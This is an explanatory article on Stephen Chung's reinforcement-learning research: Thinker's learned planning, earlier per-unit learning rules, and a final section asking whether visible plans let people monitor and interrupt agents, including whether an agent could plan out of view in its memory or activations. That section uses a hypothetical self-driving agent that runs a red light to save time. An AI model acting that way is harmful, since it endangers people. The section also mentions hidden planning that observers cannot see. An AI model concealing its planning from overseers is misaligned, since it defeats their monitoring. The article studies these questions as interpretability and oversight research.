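# Stephen Chung's Thinker: agents that learn to plan and show their plans

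## Stephen Chung's research and the idea of learning to plan

Thinker is an algorithm that trains an artificial agent to plan by trying out sequences of actions in a learned simulator before acting. Stephen Chung, Ivan Anokhin and David Krueger introduced it in *Thinker* (2023), a paper for NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference. The method belongs to reinforcement learning (RL), in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Many RL agents turn what they observe into an action inside a neural network, so the action is the first thing an observer can check. Thinker's simulator produces a predicted picture for each step the agent tries, so a person can view the candidate plans before the agent carries one out.

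That could matter for safety. Someone who sees a harmful plan in advance has a chance to stop it, and someone investigating a failure can check whether the agent predicted the bad result. Both uses assume that the pictures contain what the decision depends on. But much of what an agent computes never appears in any picture, and that could include some of its planning.

Chung writes on a Cambridge laboratory page that he took a B.Sc. in quantitative finance at the University of Hong Kong, then a master's in computer science at the University of Massachusetts Amherst under Andrew Barto, co-author of the standard textbook on RL. He went on to a PhD in engineering at Cambridge under Krueger, with a thesis called "Learning to Plan with Reinforcement Learning". Cambridge's Harding scholarship programme lists him as Ming Hay Chung. He writes on his page there that after the doctorate he started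 Dualverse AI, a company that has built the Station, a miniature research world for AI agents.

### One position in Sokoban

Sokoban, the puzzle used as the main test of Thinker, shows why an agent would need to plan. A worker in a walled room has to get four boxes onto four marked squares. The worker can push a box but not pull one, so some mistakes are permanent. If the worker pushes a box into a corner that isn't a marked square, the box is stuck there and the level can't be solved, but the game continues.

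Suppose the worker stands just to the left of a box, and a target lies two squares to the box's right. One empty row, with no targets, separates the box from the top wall. Two pushes to the right put the box on the target. The worker could also step down, step right and push the box up against the wall. The worker could then no longer get above the box to push it back down, so the box could only slide along a row without targets.

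The program that moves the worker is the *agent*. The *state* is what the agent observes, here an image of the whole room, and an *action* is a step in one of the four directions. After every action the agent receives a *reward*, a number chosen by the task's designer. Suppose that each step gives a reward of −0.1 and that a box arriving on a target gives 1. A *policy* is the agent's rule for picking an action in each state, usually a network that gives a probability for every action. The *value* of a state is the total future reward expected from it when the agent follows its policy, with a reward *k* steps later multiplied by γᵏ. Later rewards count for less because γ is a number slightly below 1. Chung and colleagues used 0.97 in Sokoban.

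With these numbers, the first push to the right brings −0.1 and the second brings 0.9, for a total of −0.1 + 0.97 × 0.9, or about 0.77, plus whatever the other boxes bring later. The three steps that end against the wall total about −0.29 and leave a position of low value, because one box can never bring a reward and the level can never be finished. The immediate reward doesn't distinguish the two courses, because the first step of each brings −0.1.

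An agent might still choose correctly out of habit, if practice has given it a policy that pushes right in positions like this one. Otherwise it can use a *world model*, a learned simulator that predicts what follows an action. Given the current picture and the action "push right", the model predicts the next picture and the next reward. A *rollout* is one imagined sequence of actions together with its predicted results. *Planning* means consulting a simulator or world model before choosing an action, and here two rollouts are enough to reveal the trap.

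### Who writes the planning procedure?

A planning system needs some way to choose which rollouts to try. In most of the famous systems, a programmer fixed the method in advance. The best-known method is Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which grows a tree whose root is the current position and whose branches are possible moves. In each simulation, the program walks down from the root, always taking the move that scores highest under a fixed formula, commonly Q + c√(ln N / n). Here Q is the average return from earlier simulations through that move, n is the number of times the search has tried the move, N is the number of times it has visited the position, and c is a constant. The first term favours moves that have turned out well, and the second favours moves the search has hardly tried. When the walk reaches a new position, the program adds it to the tree, estimates its value and uses the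 estimate to update the averages along the path. It repeats this process from the root until it has used its allotted simulations, then plays a move, typically the one it visited most.

AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, planned with MCTS. Its successor MuZero learned its own world model, yet the search through that model remained hand-written.

In learned planning, the agent chooses which moves to try in the model and when to abandon a line of moves, and it must use the results. During training, the reward from the real task shapes both these choices and the agent's real moves. Chung and colleagues say such agents are rare because they must learn to search for promising plans, judge each one, compare them and carry out the best, all at the same time. MCTS has these steps built in, so it doesn't have to learn them. A learned world model makes learning to plan harder because its predictions may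 be wrong early in training.

On an older version of his scholarship page, Chung uses how people behave to explain why he would replace a planning procedure that works. A tennis player facing an unfamiliar shot may think through what would happen from one angle and from another, while someone driving home relies on habit. He concludes that planning should be "a flexible and learnable process instead of a fixed process". On his later page, he adds that hand-written methods are largely confined to restricted domains such as board games and often cannot cope with the complexity of real environments. He also calls learned planning essential for general intelligence.

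The second argument overstates the history a little, because MuZero used its tree search on Atari video games as well as on board games. It is easier to document how much computation hand-written search can require. MCTS needed about 2,000 simulations to do well at Sokoban, according to earlier work that Chung and colleagues cite. The tennis and driving comparison supports flexible planning more directly than learned planning, because a programmer could write a rule that searches longer in unfamiliar positions. The case for learning depends on the separate claim that nobody can write that rule well for every environment, which seems plausible. The 2023 version of Thinker is also only partly flexible, since it learns what to try in the model but takes a fixed number of steps there before every real move.

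### Networks of self-interested units

Chung's work at Amherst concerned much smaller agents, the individual units of a neural network. A unit receives numbers through weighted incoming connections and passes its output on through weighted outgoing ones. *Hidden* units send their output only to other units. They are usually trained by backpropagation, which starts from the error at the output and works backwards through the layers to compute how each weight contributed. Many neuroscientists doubt that brains do this, because backpropagation needs information that is not available at the connection it changes and a backward path whose weights mirror those of the forward path.

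An older line of research, to which Barto contributed in the 1980s, treats each unit in a neural network as a small RL agent. Each unit fires at random, with a probability that depends on its inputs, and the whole network then receives one reward. Ronald Williams's REINFORCE rule of 1992 changes each incoming weight by α × R × (H − p) × S, where R is the reward, H is 1 if the unit fired and 0 if it did not, p is the probability that it would fire, S is the input on that connection and α is a small step size. If a unit fires and the reward is positive, it becomes more likely to fire on the same inputs. Williams proved that, on average, these changes push the network towards more reward.

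REINFORCE's changes are right on average, but any single change is mostly noise. *Structural Credit Assignment with Coordinated Exploration* (Chung, 2023) explains why with the example of a town of 99 voters. Two unknown candidates, John and Peter, stand for mayor, and everyone votes by flipping a coin. You vote for John, Peter wins, and the town has a bad year. REINFORCE then makes you more likely to vote for Peter next time. But your vote decided the result only if the other 98 people split evenly, which happens about 8% of the time. Otherwise, you are learning from an outcome you had no influence on. In a town of 9,999 voters, the chance that your vote is decisive falls to about 0.8%. Similarly, a hidden unit in a large network usually learns from outcomes it had little influence on.

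Chung's answer was to give each hidden unit its own reward. *Learning by Competition of Self-Interested Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Chung, 2020), which he presented at the AAAI conference in 2022, starts from the idea that a unit's outgoing weights indicate how useful it is. The next layer learns to give a large weight to a helpful signal, while the weight on random noise drifts towards zero. Researchers had used this measure since the 1960s to find and replace weak units. Chung used it as a reward, and called the method Weight Maximization because each hidden unit learns to increase the norm, or overall size, of its outgoing weights.

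In a network with one hidden unit and one output unit, the hidden unit either fires or doesn't, the output unit acts on that signal, and the environment returns a reward. The output unit learns from this reward by REINFORCE, which changes the weight on its connection from the hidden unit. The hidden unit's own reward is the old weight multiplied by the change. If the weight rises from 0.5 to 0.6, that reward is 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.05. It is also 0.05 if the weight goes from −0.5 to −0.6, because a unit that reliably signals against an action is useful too. With several outgoing connections, the products are added up, and the total is half the change in the squared norm of the outgoing weights, apart from a negligible term.

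This helps because the new reward depends on the unit's own output. An on/off unit that was off sent nothing forward, so its outgoing weights don't change and its reward for that round is zero. In the town, this would mean judging each voter by how much other people came to rely on their advice.

Hidden units in this scheme are not trained directly on the network's reward, so Chung had to show that their goal agrees with the network's. He proved that the two agree approximately. On average, the direction in which a hidden unit learns equals the direction that raises the network's expected reward, plus an error on the order of ‖v‖², where v is the unit's outgoing weights. These errors accumulate through the layers. Exact agreement holds only in special cases, such as a piecewise linear network with a piecewise linear reward. Chung points out that the possible mismatch grows as a unit does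 better at its own goal. He calls this "goal misalignment", a term that here describes gradients, not an AI system's intentions. His remedy is weight decay, which steadily pulls all weights towards zero. It also makes the units compete, because each layer now has a limited amount of weight to distribute among the units below it.

Chung compared training methods on four small tasks, using networks with two hidden layers of 64 and 32 units. In the multiplexer task, four bits of a 20-bit input form an address, and the network has to report the bit stored there. It receives a reward of 1 if right and −1 if wrong. The other three tasks are standard control problems: balancing a pole, swinging up a jointed arm and landing a spacecraft. The scores below are averages over all training episodes and ten runs, so a method that learns sooner scores higher.

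| Training method for the hidden units | Multiplexer | CartPole | Acrobot | LunarLander |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 0.29 | 164 | −134 | −94 |
| Weight Maximization | 0.81 | 390 | −97 | 111 |
| Straight-through backpropagation | 0.76 | 421 | −99 | 48 |
| Backpropagation | 0.84 | 412 | −92 | 72 |

Weight Maximization beat REINFORCE by a wide margin on every task. It did slightly worse than ordinary backpropagation on every task except LunarLander, where it did better. The backpropagation results in the last row differ in unit type as well as training method, because backpropagation trained smooth units and the other methods trained on/off units. Straight-through backpropagation is a closer comparison because it also trains on/off units, treating them as smooth when it computes the update. Weight Maximization beat it on three of the four tasks.

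Chung also varied the size of the network on the multiplexer task, which bears directly on the voting argument. REINFORCE did best at a quarter of the standard size and got worse as the network grew, while Weight Maximization and backpropagation kept improving. One would expect this result if the shared reward was limiting REINFORCE. The tasks are tiny, though, and the version designed to resemble slow biological synapses scored only 39 on LunarLander.

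The approximation in the proof mattered in practice. In a follow-up report, *Unbiased Weight Maximization* (2023), Chung ran the method without weight decay. It learned fast for the first million episodes, then deteriorated as the weights grew. This happened because the method estimates the difference in reward between firing and staying silent from the slope of the reward curve at one end, which is accurate only if the curve is straight. Measuring the slope at a random point between the two ends removes the bias, and the corrected rule worked well at every network size he tried. However, it needs more computation, by a factor that grows with the width of the layer, and smooth units trained with backpropagation still learned faster.

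MAP Propagation, the other method from this period, keeps the single shared reward and removes noise from the units' actions instead. Chung described it in *MAP Propagation Algorithm* (2020), which appeared at NeurIPS in 2021. The network first acts with random hidden values as usual. It then holds the input and the chosen action fixed and shifts the hidden values, in 20 small steps, towards the combination that is most probable given both. (MAP stands for *maximum a posteriori*, the statistical name for such an estimate.) REINFORCE updates the weights only after these steps. In the town, this is like everyone forgetting their own ballot and believing that they voted for the winner, so that all 99 of them count Peter's bad year against him.

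For hidden units with normally distributed outputs, Chung proved that once the values have settled, the REINFORCE update is identical to one computed by a form of backpropagation. Consistent with this, MAP Propagation averaged 460 on CartPole, against 459 for backpropagation and 47 for REINFORCE. On MountainCar, where a car must rock back and forth to get up a hill, MAP Propagation reached the goal in every run, while most backpropagation runs got stuck early. The method needs 20 times as many layer updates as backpropagation, although the layers can run in parallel. It also still needs feedback weights that mirror the forward ones, so part of the biological objection remains.

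Thinker uses neither method. It trains its networks with a standard RL algorithm and changes the agent's environment. The connection Chung does state is his curiosity about how abilities such as planning can arise in brains. He describes it as a miracle that neurons with simple learning rules give rise to intelligence when grouped together. For *Thinker*, Chung and colleagues also took inspiration from a hypothesis they trace to the neuroscientist György Buzsáki, that the brain plans through "internalized actions", using much the same machinery whether an action is sent to the world or to an internal model of it. If that is right, trying a move in imagination is another kind of action, and an ordinary RL algorithm can learn when to take it.

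## How Thinker learns to plan

Thinker turns each move in the real environment into a stage of 20 steps. For the first 19 steps the agent acts in the world model, and on the 20th it acts in the real environment. The agent trains on all 20, as if playing a longer game in which most of the moves are imaginary.

### One stage

The stage begins with the world model at the current real state, the root of a small tree. At each imagined step, the agent picks a move and decides whether to reset. The next imagined move starts from the root after a reset and otherwise continues from the predicted state. The program forces a reset after five moves in a row, because a learned model may be unreliable further ahead. Nineteen steps allow three rollouts of five moves and one of four, or more rollouts if they are shorter.

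In the Sokoban position from the previous section, the agent could spend two steps pushing the box onto its target, reset, and spend three more on the route that jams the box against the wall. To make such rollouts comparable, the program gives each one a *rollout return*:

g = γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γⁿrₙ + γⁿ⁺¹v

Here r₁ to rₙ are the predicted rewards for the n imagined moves, v is the predicted value of the state where the rollout stops, and γ is the discount. Suppose γ is 0.97 and a rollout of three moves has predicted rewards of 0, 0 and 1 and stops in a state worth 5. Its return is 0.97³ × 1 + 0.97⁴ × 5, or about 5.34. Another rollout stops after one unrewarded move in a state worth 4.8, so its return is 0.97² × 4.8, or about 4.52, and the first rollout looks better. The formula discounts even the first reward once, but this extra factor is the same for every rollout from the root, so it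 doesn't change the ranking. With the value term, the agent doesn't have to imagine a level to its end.

After each imagined step, the agent receives a summary of the tree. For each possible move from the root, the summary gives the number of visits and the mean and highest returns of the rollouts through that move. It gives the same figures for the state the agent has just reached in imagination. The mean and maximum can differ, since a move that opens one winning line and several dead ends has a high maximum but a mediocre mean. Chung and colleagues call these figures hints and modelled them on MCTS. The summary usually has fewer than 100 numbers, whereas 19 Sokoban pictures of 80 by 80 pixels with three colour channels would have about 365,000.

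In the main experiments, the agent also receives the world model's internal activations for the current imagined state, but not the predicted pictures, which the model decodes from part of those activations. A person watching the rollouts therefore sees different data from what the agent uses to choose between them.

The agent receives rewards from the environment only for real steps, so an imagined step helps it only by leading to a better real step later. To keep the sums of rewards consistent, Chung and colleagues spread the discount over the stage. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by about 0.9985, which comes to 0.97 over 20 steps.

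The agent learns even though 19 of every 20 steps earn no reward. The training algorithm, IMPALA, is an actor-critic method: an *actor* picks actions while a *critic* estimates the reward still to come, and an action becomes more likely if its result looks better than the critic had estimated. Chung and colleagues conjecture that sparse rewards cause no trouble because the critic can raise its estimate as soon as an imagined move reveals a better sequence of moves than any found so far. The move then gets credit before any real box has moved.

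Chung and his colleagues also tried a more direct incentive, a "planning reward" for raising the highest return found in the stage. They reduced this reward to zero over training. They did not apply it to real moves, because an agent could then keep collecting it by standing still and imagining good plans. Leaving the reward out made no significant difference to performance.

### A world model in two parts

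The world model also starts out untrained, and learns from the agent's 200,000 most recent real moves. One of its two networks predicts the next picture, the reward and whether the episode ends. The other takes the starting state, the moves and those predicted pictures, and predicts the value and a *base policy*, which involves no planning. The search improves on the base policy's choices, and the base policy learns to copy the real moves the agent makes after planning, so the next search starts from a better base policy.

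Dividing the model this way lets the second network learn to ignore the predicted pictures if they are poor. If they are good, it can use them as a shortcut, for instance by assigning a high value to a picture of a nearly finished level.

Chung and colleagues train the model to predict frames with a *feature loss*, which passes the predicted and actual frames through the first layers of the value-and-policy network and compares the outputs. They chose this over a pixel loss, the total squared difference between the predicted and actual pixels. In the Atari game Breakout, a model trained with pixel loss drew sharp frames with the ball missing, because the ball is hard to predict and covers so few pixels that omitting it barely raises the loss. The network's first layers have learned to respond to whatever affects value and choice of move, so under the feature loss a missing ball produces a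 large error, and the model usually learned to draw the ball early in training. By the same logic, though, the feature loss does little to train the model to draw anything that doesn't affect reward.

The feature loss helped only slightly in Sokoban, probably because every part of the picture matters about equally there. A single network that predicted no pictures, like MuZero's model, did much worse than Thinker's two-part model, which does predict them.

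### Results on Sokoban and Atari

Chung and colleagues trained Thinker on a public set of 900,000 Sokoban levels and averaged the results over five runs. After 50 million frames, Thinker solved 95% of levels, while the same learning algorithm without Thinker solved 57%. The two agents had similar networks, so the comparison is the most direct evidence that planning helps.

| Method | Solved at 20 million frames | Solved at 50 million frames |
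|---|---|---|
| Thinker | 88% | 95% |
| DRC, as published | 80% | 93% |
| DRC, rerun for the Thinker paper | 68% | 92% |
| Dreamer-v3 | 12% | 32% |
| MuZero | 0% | 21% |

Thinker's closest rival, DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), has no world model. Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, showed that it still behaves like a planner in several ways, and *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents evidence of plans in its activations. Thinker's lead over DRC is clear early in training but small by 50 million frames. Guez and colleagues trained DRC for a billion frames, by which point it solved 99% of levels. DRC also takes less computing time. On the same two-processor machine, a Sokoban run took about two days with DRC and seven with Thinker, so DRC could have trained on about three and a half times as many frames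 in the time Thinker needed.

The MuZero row shows a result from early in MuZero's training. Chung and colleagues took the figure from *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020), by Jessica Hamrick and colleagues. By the end of that training, MuZero solved 97% of levels with only 25 simulations per move. MuZero therefore does learn Sokoban, though slowly, and hand-written search does not always need the 2,000 simulations that earlier work required.

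MuZero's world model also accounted for some of its slowness. Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) gave MuZero Thinker's two-part model in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, a study mainly about forecasting an agent's moves from its plans. With that model, MuZero did better than it had in the 2023 comparison, but Thinker still outperformed it and closely reproduced its own original results. The gap between 21% and 95% therefore reflects both a better model and learned planning.

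The second test was 57 Atari games, with 200 million frames of training for each. Scores are scaled so that random play is 0% and a human player is 100%. The median was 261% with Thinker and 102% for the same learner without it. Rainbow, a strong agent without a world model, had a median of 223%, and LASER, one of the best at the time, had 431%. Chung and colleagues tuned their settings only on Sokoban, and they suspect that learning to plan needs more than 200 million frames to pay off. They ran most of the games only once, which is a weakness because scores can vary widely between runs. In Battle Zone, one of five games that they ran three times, the scores were 78,740, 31,110 and 34,460.

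Thinker's effect often varied greatly between games. It did best in fast-moving ones. In the shooting game Chopper Command, the learner scored 1,046 without Thinker and 843,973 with it, and Thinker's base policy, acting without any search, scored 43,691. Imagining where a missile will be in five steps is plausibly very useful in such a game. In Breakout, the agent sometimes missed the ball in its imagination and then hit it in the game, presumably because the rollout had shown which moves to avoid. But in Alien, the score fell from 13,869 without Thinker to 230 with it. Chung and colleagues suggest that the model's activations may sometimes be harder to learn from than the screen, and that training became unstable in some games.

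### How the trained agent searches

Nothing in the method forces the agent to search sensibly, so Chung and colleagues examined 20,000 stages of Sokoban to see what it had learned. MCTS returns to the root each time it adds a new position to its tree, but the trained agent usually continues for several moves past the last familiar position. When the researchers raised the depth limit from five to ten, it searched deeper still. It tended to reset when a rollout was turning out worse than the model had predicted for the root, for instance after imagining pushing a box into a corner. Chung and colleagues think this deep, narrow search is closer to how people plan, since we tend to follow a promising idea for a while before we consider another.

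The agent's real moves depended on both returns and visits, and the highest return was the best single predictor. In one comparison, MCTS played its most visited move more than 80% of the time, but only about half of its moves had the highest return.

To measure the search's efficiency, they let MCTS plan with the trained agent's own world model and repeatedly doubled its simulation budget. MCTS needed 1,280 simulations per move to match what the agent achieved with a 20-step stage. This large gap applies to this particular model, which the agent had spent its whole training learning to use. The agent could also read the model's activations, which MCTS ignores. Hamrick's MuZero, whose model and search had trained together, managed with 25 simulations.

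A separate experiment isolates the search better. Chung and colleagues replaced the learned model with the true rules of Sokoban, fixed the base policy at a level barely above random play, and hid the room from the agent, so it had to choose moves using only the tree summary. With stages of ten steps, the agent did about as well as a program that tries every sequence of three moves, which takes 155 simulated moves. With stages of 40, it beat a program that tries every sequence of five, which takes 3,905. So the agent does learn a search procedure, one that needs far fewer simulated moves than exhaustive search. It still solved fewer than 30% of the levels, because the base policy could not improve.

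Removing parts of the full system tells a similar story:

- When random moves replaced the imagined ones, performance dropped sharply, so it matters which rollouts the agent tries.
- Without the base policy and its value estimates, the agent failed to learn. It could no longer judge a rollout that stopped before the end of a level.
- Without the hints, it learned more slowly and ended up slightly worse. Without memory of earlier steps, it did just as well as before. Without both, it failed to learn to plan, because it had no way to recall rollouts it had already tried.

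An agent with memory can mostly do without the hints, but it can't replace the value estimates. This matters because the hints are hand-written bookkeeping borrowed from MCTS, and one could object that they do some of the planning that the agent is supposed to learn.

More planning also stopped helping fairly early, with the full system reaching its best results in Sokoban at ten steps per stage. With only one step per stage, the agent couldn't imagine any moves before acting, and it did worse than the plain learner. Chung and colleagues guessed that it relied on the value estimate it was given and neglected the Sokoban room itself. Hiding the summary at random 20% of the time brought performance back to the plain learner's level, which fits that guess.

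### Limits, and an agent that can stop planning

The most obvious drawback is that Thinker is slow. A Sokoban run took seven days with Thinker and one day with the plain learner. That isn't unusual for methods with a world model, since Dreamer-v3 needed about eight days on the same machine and MuZero ten. Replacing the agent's memory with a simpler network would cut Thinker's time to about three days without hurting performance.

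The model is also deterministic, so it predicts exactly one outcome for each move. In an environment with randomness, a rollout shows one possible future without indicating that others are possible.

Thinker is also limited by planning in single button presses. In games where one press barely changes anything, five presses don't reach far enough to be worth comparing. Chung and colleagues give Q*bert as an example, because its hero takes five or more actions to hop to the next block. Their scores don't support that example very well, since the search raised the Q*bert score from 20,185 for the base policy to 34,849. The score without Thinker was 18,492. Bank Heist, another game with slow movement, fits better, since the search added nothing to the base policy there. Chung and colleagues suggest letting the agent plan in larger units, such as a whole hop, but Thinker can't do this.

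The planning stage also has a fixed length, so the agent spends as many steps on an obvious move as on a hard position. *Dynamic Thinker*, Wang's 2025 workshop paper on work with Jerry Xia, Stephen Chung and Amy Greenwald, addresses this by adding an action that ends the search. Each step also carries a small penalty, so the agent has to learn when more planning is worthwhile.

The test was a small packing puzzle in which the agent adds items one at a time to a knapsack that holds 20 pounds. It chooses from nine items with different weights and values, and the best possible packing earns a total of 1. For each penalty size, Wang compared the new agent with the fixed search length that did best. At a penalty of 0.0005 per step, the new agent scored 0.960 with 4.5 steps per move, while a fixed length of nine steps scored 0.948. The new agent outperformed the best fixed length at every penalty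 tested in this version of the puzzle.

Results were more mixed when a perfect packing earned a bonus of 2. The new agent scored higher at moderate penalties but lower at the extremes, with 2.672 against 2.767 with no penalty and 2.108 against 2.389 at the heaviest. It still distributed its search sensibly. In the plain puzzle, it didn't search before the first item and searched more as the knapsack filled. With the bonus, where one bad first choice can rule out a perfect packing, it often used the full 20 steps before the first item. These puzzles often end after three or four moves, and the search calls a simulator that follows the exact rules. Whether an agent can learn when to stop searching if its world model is learned and sometimes wrong remains untested.

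## Do visible plans make an agent safer?

Chung and his co-authors have argued for visible plans in two papers. *Thinker* lists interpretability as one of the method's five advantages. Chung and his colleagues think that seeing an agent's plan in advance gives more insight than having a network such as DRC plan "in a black box fashion".

Chung makes the safety argument in his 2024 prediction study with Scott Niekum and David Krueger. They imagine a self-driving car that runs a red light to save time. Someone who could predict this would have a chance to step in. They describe interrupting the agent as a last resort, to use alongside methods such as shielding, which blocks any action that breaks a set rule.

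Chung doesn't seem to have published an essay or post on AI risk. An early profile of him by the Harding Distinguished Postgraduate Scholars Programme lists AI alignment last among four research interests. His later page there, *Dr Ming Hay Chung*, doesn't mention safety. The argument therefore has to be reconstructed from the papers, and it seems to need five premises:

- People can read the plan.
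- The plan guides what the agent does.
- Someone who has the plan can predict the agent's actions and their effects.
- The agent does little deliberating out of view.
- The warning comes early enough to act on.

### Can people read the plans?

With a good world model, the pictures are easy to follow. In Chung and colleagues' illustrated example, the agent imagines pushing different boxes towards targets in four rollouts, then follows the third for its next five real moves. The predicted frames are almost perfect.

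A poor model produces much less useful pictures. For the 2024 study, Chung and colleagues made prediction harder in three ways. When the model had a quarter of the usual channels in its core, it drew the worker pushing a box through a wall. When the game ignored a quarter of the agent's moves at random, the worker gradually faded from the predicted frames. When the game displayed the worker up to a square away from its true position, the worker vanished from the frames.

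Chung's studies didn't test whether people understand such pictures. The nearest evidence is a 2025 study by Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, in which 70 people tried to work out why a simulated robot had failed to make coffee. In each of four scenarios, the researchers had moved, removed or obstructed an object. Everyone saw a video and four snapshots, and for 37 participants each snapshot came with a generated image of what the agent would have needed to see to make the right move. These participants were significantly better at picking the cause from 16 combinations of object and change.

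So pictures from a world model can help people who aren't experts. But these participants were diagnosing a failure they had already watched, using images made for that purpose. Someone looking for danger in a Thinker agent would have to spot it among 19 imagined moves, most of which the agent will never make.

### Do the plans predict what the agent does?

A Thinker agent relies on its rollouts, since its performance dropped sharply when random moves replaced the imagined ones. But it imagines several courses of action, and the pictures don't show which one it will choose. MuZero's choice is easier to predict from its search, because it typically plays the move its tree search visited most.

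In a 2024 study, Chung and colleagues measured how much the plans reveal. They trained four kinds of agent on Sokoban for 25 million moves each. MuZero and Thinker plan explicitly, by calling a world model. DRC plans implicitly, inside its activations. The fourth, IMPALA, doesn't plan; it is the learning algorithm that Thinker uses, run here without a world model.

A separate neural network, the predictor, then learned to forecast each agent's behaviour from up to 50,000 of its moves. The researchers tested it on another 10,000. It had two tasks:

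- **Actions.** The predictor had to name the agent's next five moves, and a forecast counted only if all five were right.
- **Events.** The researchers painted a random empty square blue, which had no effect on the game. The predictor had to say whether the agent would stand on that square within five moves.

For comparison, one version of the predictor got only the current state and the agent's current move as input. The others also got part of the agent's *inner state*, which is everything the agent computes while choosing an action. For MuZero, that part was the most visited rollout, and for DRC and IMPALA it was activations. For Thinker, it was all the rollouts and the tree summaries, because the researchers couldn't tell in advance which rollout the agent would follow.

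With the full training data, access to MuZero's plan raised the accuracy of action prediction from 40% to 87%. If errors on successive moves were independent, accuracy per move would have risen from about 83% to 97%. Thinker's plans gave a similar gain, and event prediction also improved significantly for both agents. Some of the remaining errors are unavoidable because an agent that plans again after every real move can depart from its earlier plan.

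Activations helped less, moderately improving action prediction for DRC and IMPALA but not event prediction. Chung and colleagues think the agents may ignore the blue square because it never affects their reward.

With the feature loss alone, Thinker's world model might also have left out the blue square, so the researchers added a pixel loss for this study. The model could then show the square, and the agents performed as well as before. This is probably the best argument for a separate world model. If a badly designed reward doesn't account for red lights, training on it does little to make a network represent them, but a designer can still train a world model to draw them.

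The result supports the claim that explicit plans are informative, but it doesn't show that a person could use them as well as the predictor did. The predictor was trained on thousands of examples of how each agent's plans related to its later moves, and it may have used cues that a human viewer would miss. It also learned to predict the event from labelled examples, which are easy to collect when the event involves a blue square but scarce for a harm that rarely or never happened in the training data.

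### Simulating the agent instead

An observer can also look ahead without access to an agent's plans. Chung and colleagues ran DRC and IMPALA inside a learned world model for five moves and gave the resulting rollout to the predictor. On both tasks, the predictor did even better with these rollouts than with the plans of MuZero and Thinker. The world model was so close to the real game that the agents behaved almost identically in it, and an observer with a simulator that accurate has little need for an agent that shows its plans.

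A good simulator may be hard to get, however. In the three settings with poor models, action prediction generally lost less accuracy when it used explicit plans than when it used simulation. Chung and colleagues suggest that an agent can still plan usefully with a model that predicts images badly, as long as its predicted rewards and values are about right. But an agent acting in a bad simulation encounters states it never saw in training, and may behave very differently than it would in the real game. The researchers trained only one agent of each kind per setting, so this comparison is less reliable than the main result.

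For events, plans did better in some cases and simulation in others. That is a problem for the safety argument, because running a red light is an event. If the model is wrong about what the world will look like, an observer may correctly predict the agent's moves but not the harm they will do.

### Could the agent be planning somewhere else?

Chung and colleagues think Thinker's agent probably uses the world model's activations for all its decisions, including when to reset, but they didn't investigate how.

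The agent's memory is another place where planning could happen unseen. It has three stacked recurrent cells, each of which can draw on the last 40 steps, or two full stages. Information can therefore pass from the planning of one real move to the planning of the next without appearing in any picture. Chung and colleagues borrowed the way the cells feed into one another from DRC, a network known for planning out of sight, because it may help with planning.

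None of this shows that a Thinker agent plans in its memory, and neither paper tested for it. Removing the memory made no notable difference to performance in Sokoban, so a designer could leave it out there. The activations would be harder to remove because, in the main experiments, they give the agent its only detailed view of the room.

### Finding the plans inside DRC

The 2024 study left open why DRC's activations help with prediction. They might contain plans, or they might only describe the room in a form that is easier to learn from. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, which Chung wrote with Thomas Bush and others, gives good evidence that they contain plans. Since DRC has no world model, the paper uses a broader definition of planning, under which an agent plans if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences,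 and lets the result influence what it does.

DRC has three layers, each of which stores 32 numbers for every square of the room. It updates all three layers three times before each move. Bush and colleagues guessed that a planning network would keep track of two facts about each square:

- *Agent Approach Direction*: the direction from which the worker will next step onto the square, if it ever will.
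- *Box Push Direction*: the direction in which the worker will next push a box off the square, if it ever will.

They tested this with *linear probes*. A linear probe is a simple classifier that scores each possible answer by multiplying the activations by a set of weights and adding up the results. With 32 activations per square and five possible answers (up, down, left, right and never), a probe has only 160 weights, so it has little capacity to compute a plan itself. Probes that read DRC's activations did far better than probes that read the room directly. Drawn as arrows on the board, the answers from the DRC probes mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

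The routes also changed as the network computed. Several grew at once, some forward from a box and others backward from a target. Bush and colleagues compare this to *bidirectional search*, in which a program searches from both the start and the goal until the two searches meet. In some levels the network first planned an obvious route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers made the worker stand still for five steps before its first move, the decoded plans became more accurate.

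A probe can find information that the network never uses, so the researchers also tried to change the plans. They built levels with a short route and a long one, where DRC took the short route by default. To steer it onto the long route, they added the probe's weights for "never" to the activations along the short route, and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. An attempt counted as a success only if DRC then solved the level by the long route. They used 200 levels for the worker's route and 200 for a box's route, made by rotating and reflecting 25 designs of each type.

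| Route and weights used | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker's route, trained probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Worker's route, random probe | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, trained probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random probe | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The trained probes did much better than the random ones in every layer, though the random probes' success varied a lot. The result for boxes in the first layer was the weakest. These results are hard to explain unless DRC's choices depend on something very like a plan.

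A network can plan without showing any rollouts, so a Thinker agent's rollouts may not be all the planning it does. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a ResNet, a common type of image-processing network, and Thinker's agent contains similar layers. But researchers were able to read and alter a hidden plan, so an agent without a world model isn't necessarily a black box.

This result is in some tension with the prediction study, where DRC's activations gave only a moderate gain. One likely reason is that Bush and colleagues studied a network trained on 250 million moves, ten times as many as in the prediction study, and its plans were still developing during the first 50 million. The prediction study also used stricter scoring, counting a whole forecast as wrong if any of its five moves was wrong.

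### How DRC builds a plan

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) later worked without probes. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, they examined all 96 of a DRC network's channels by hand. A channel is a grid with one number for each square, and many had a simple meaning. For example, if a "push right" channel is active on a square, the network plans to push a box right from there. The researchers called 59 of the channels *path channels* because these hold the planned routes of the boxes and the worker.

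The network builds a route by spreading activity from square to square. Some weights first activate a few squares next to the boxes and targets. Others then extend each route by a square or so at a time, forward from a box and backward from a target. The weights for going straight are stronger than those for turning, so a route tends to turn only when it can't go straight.

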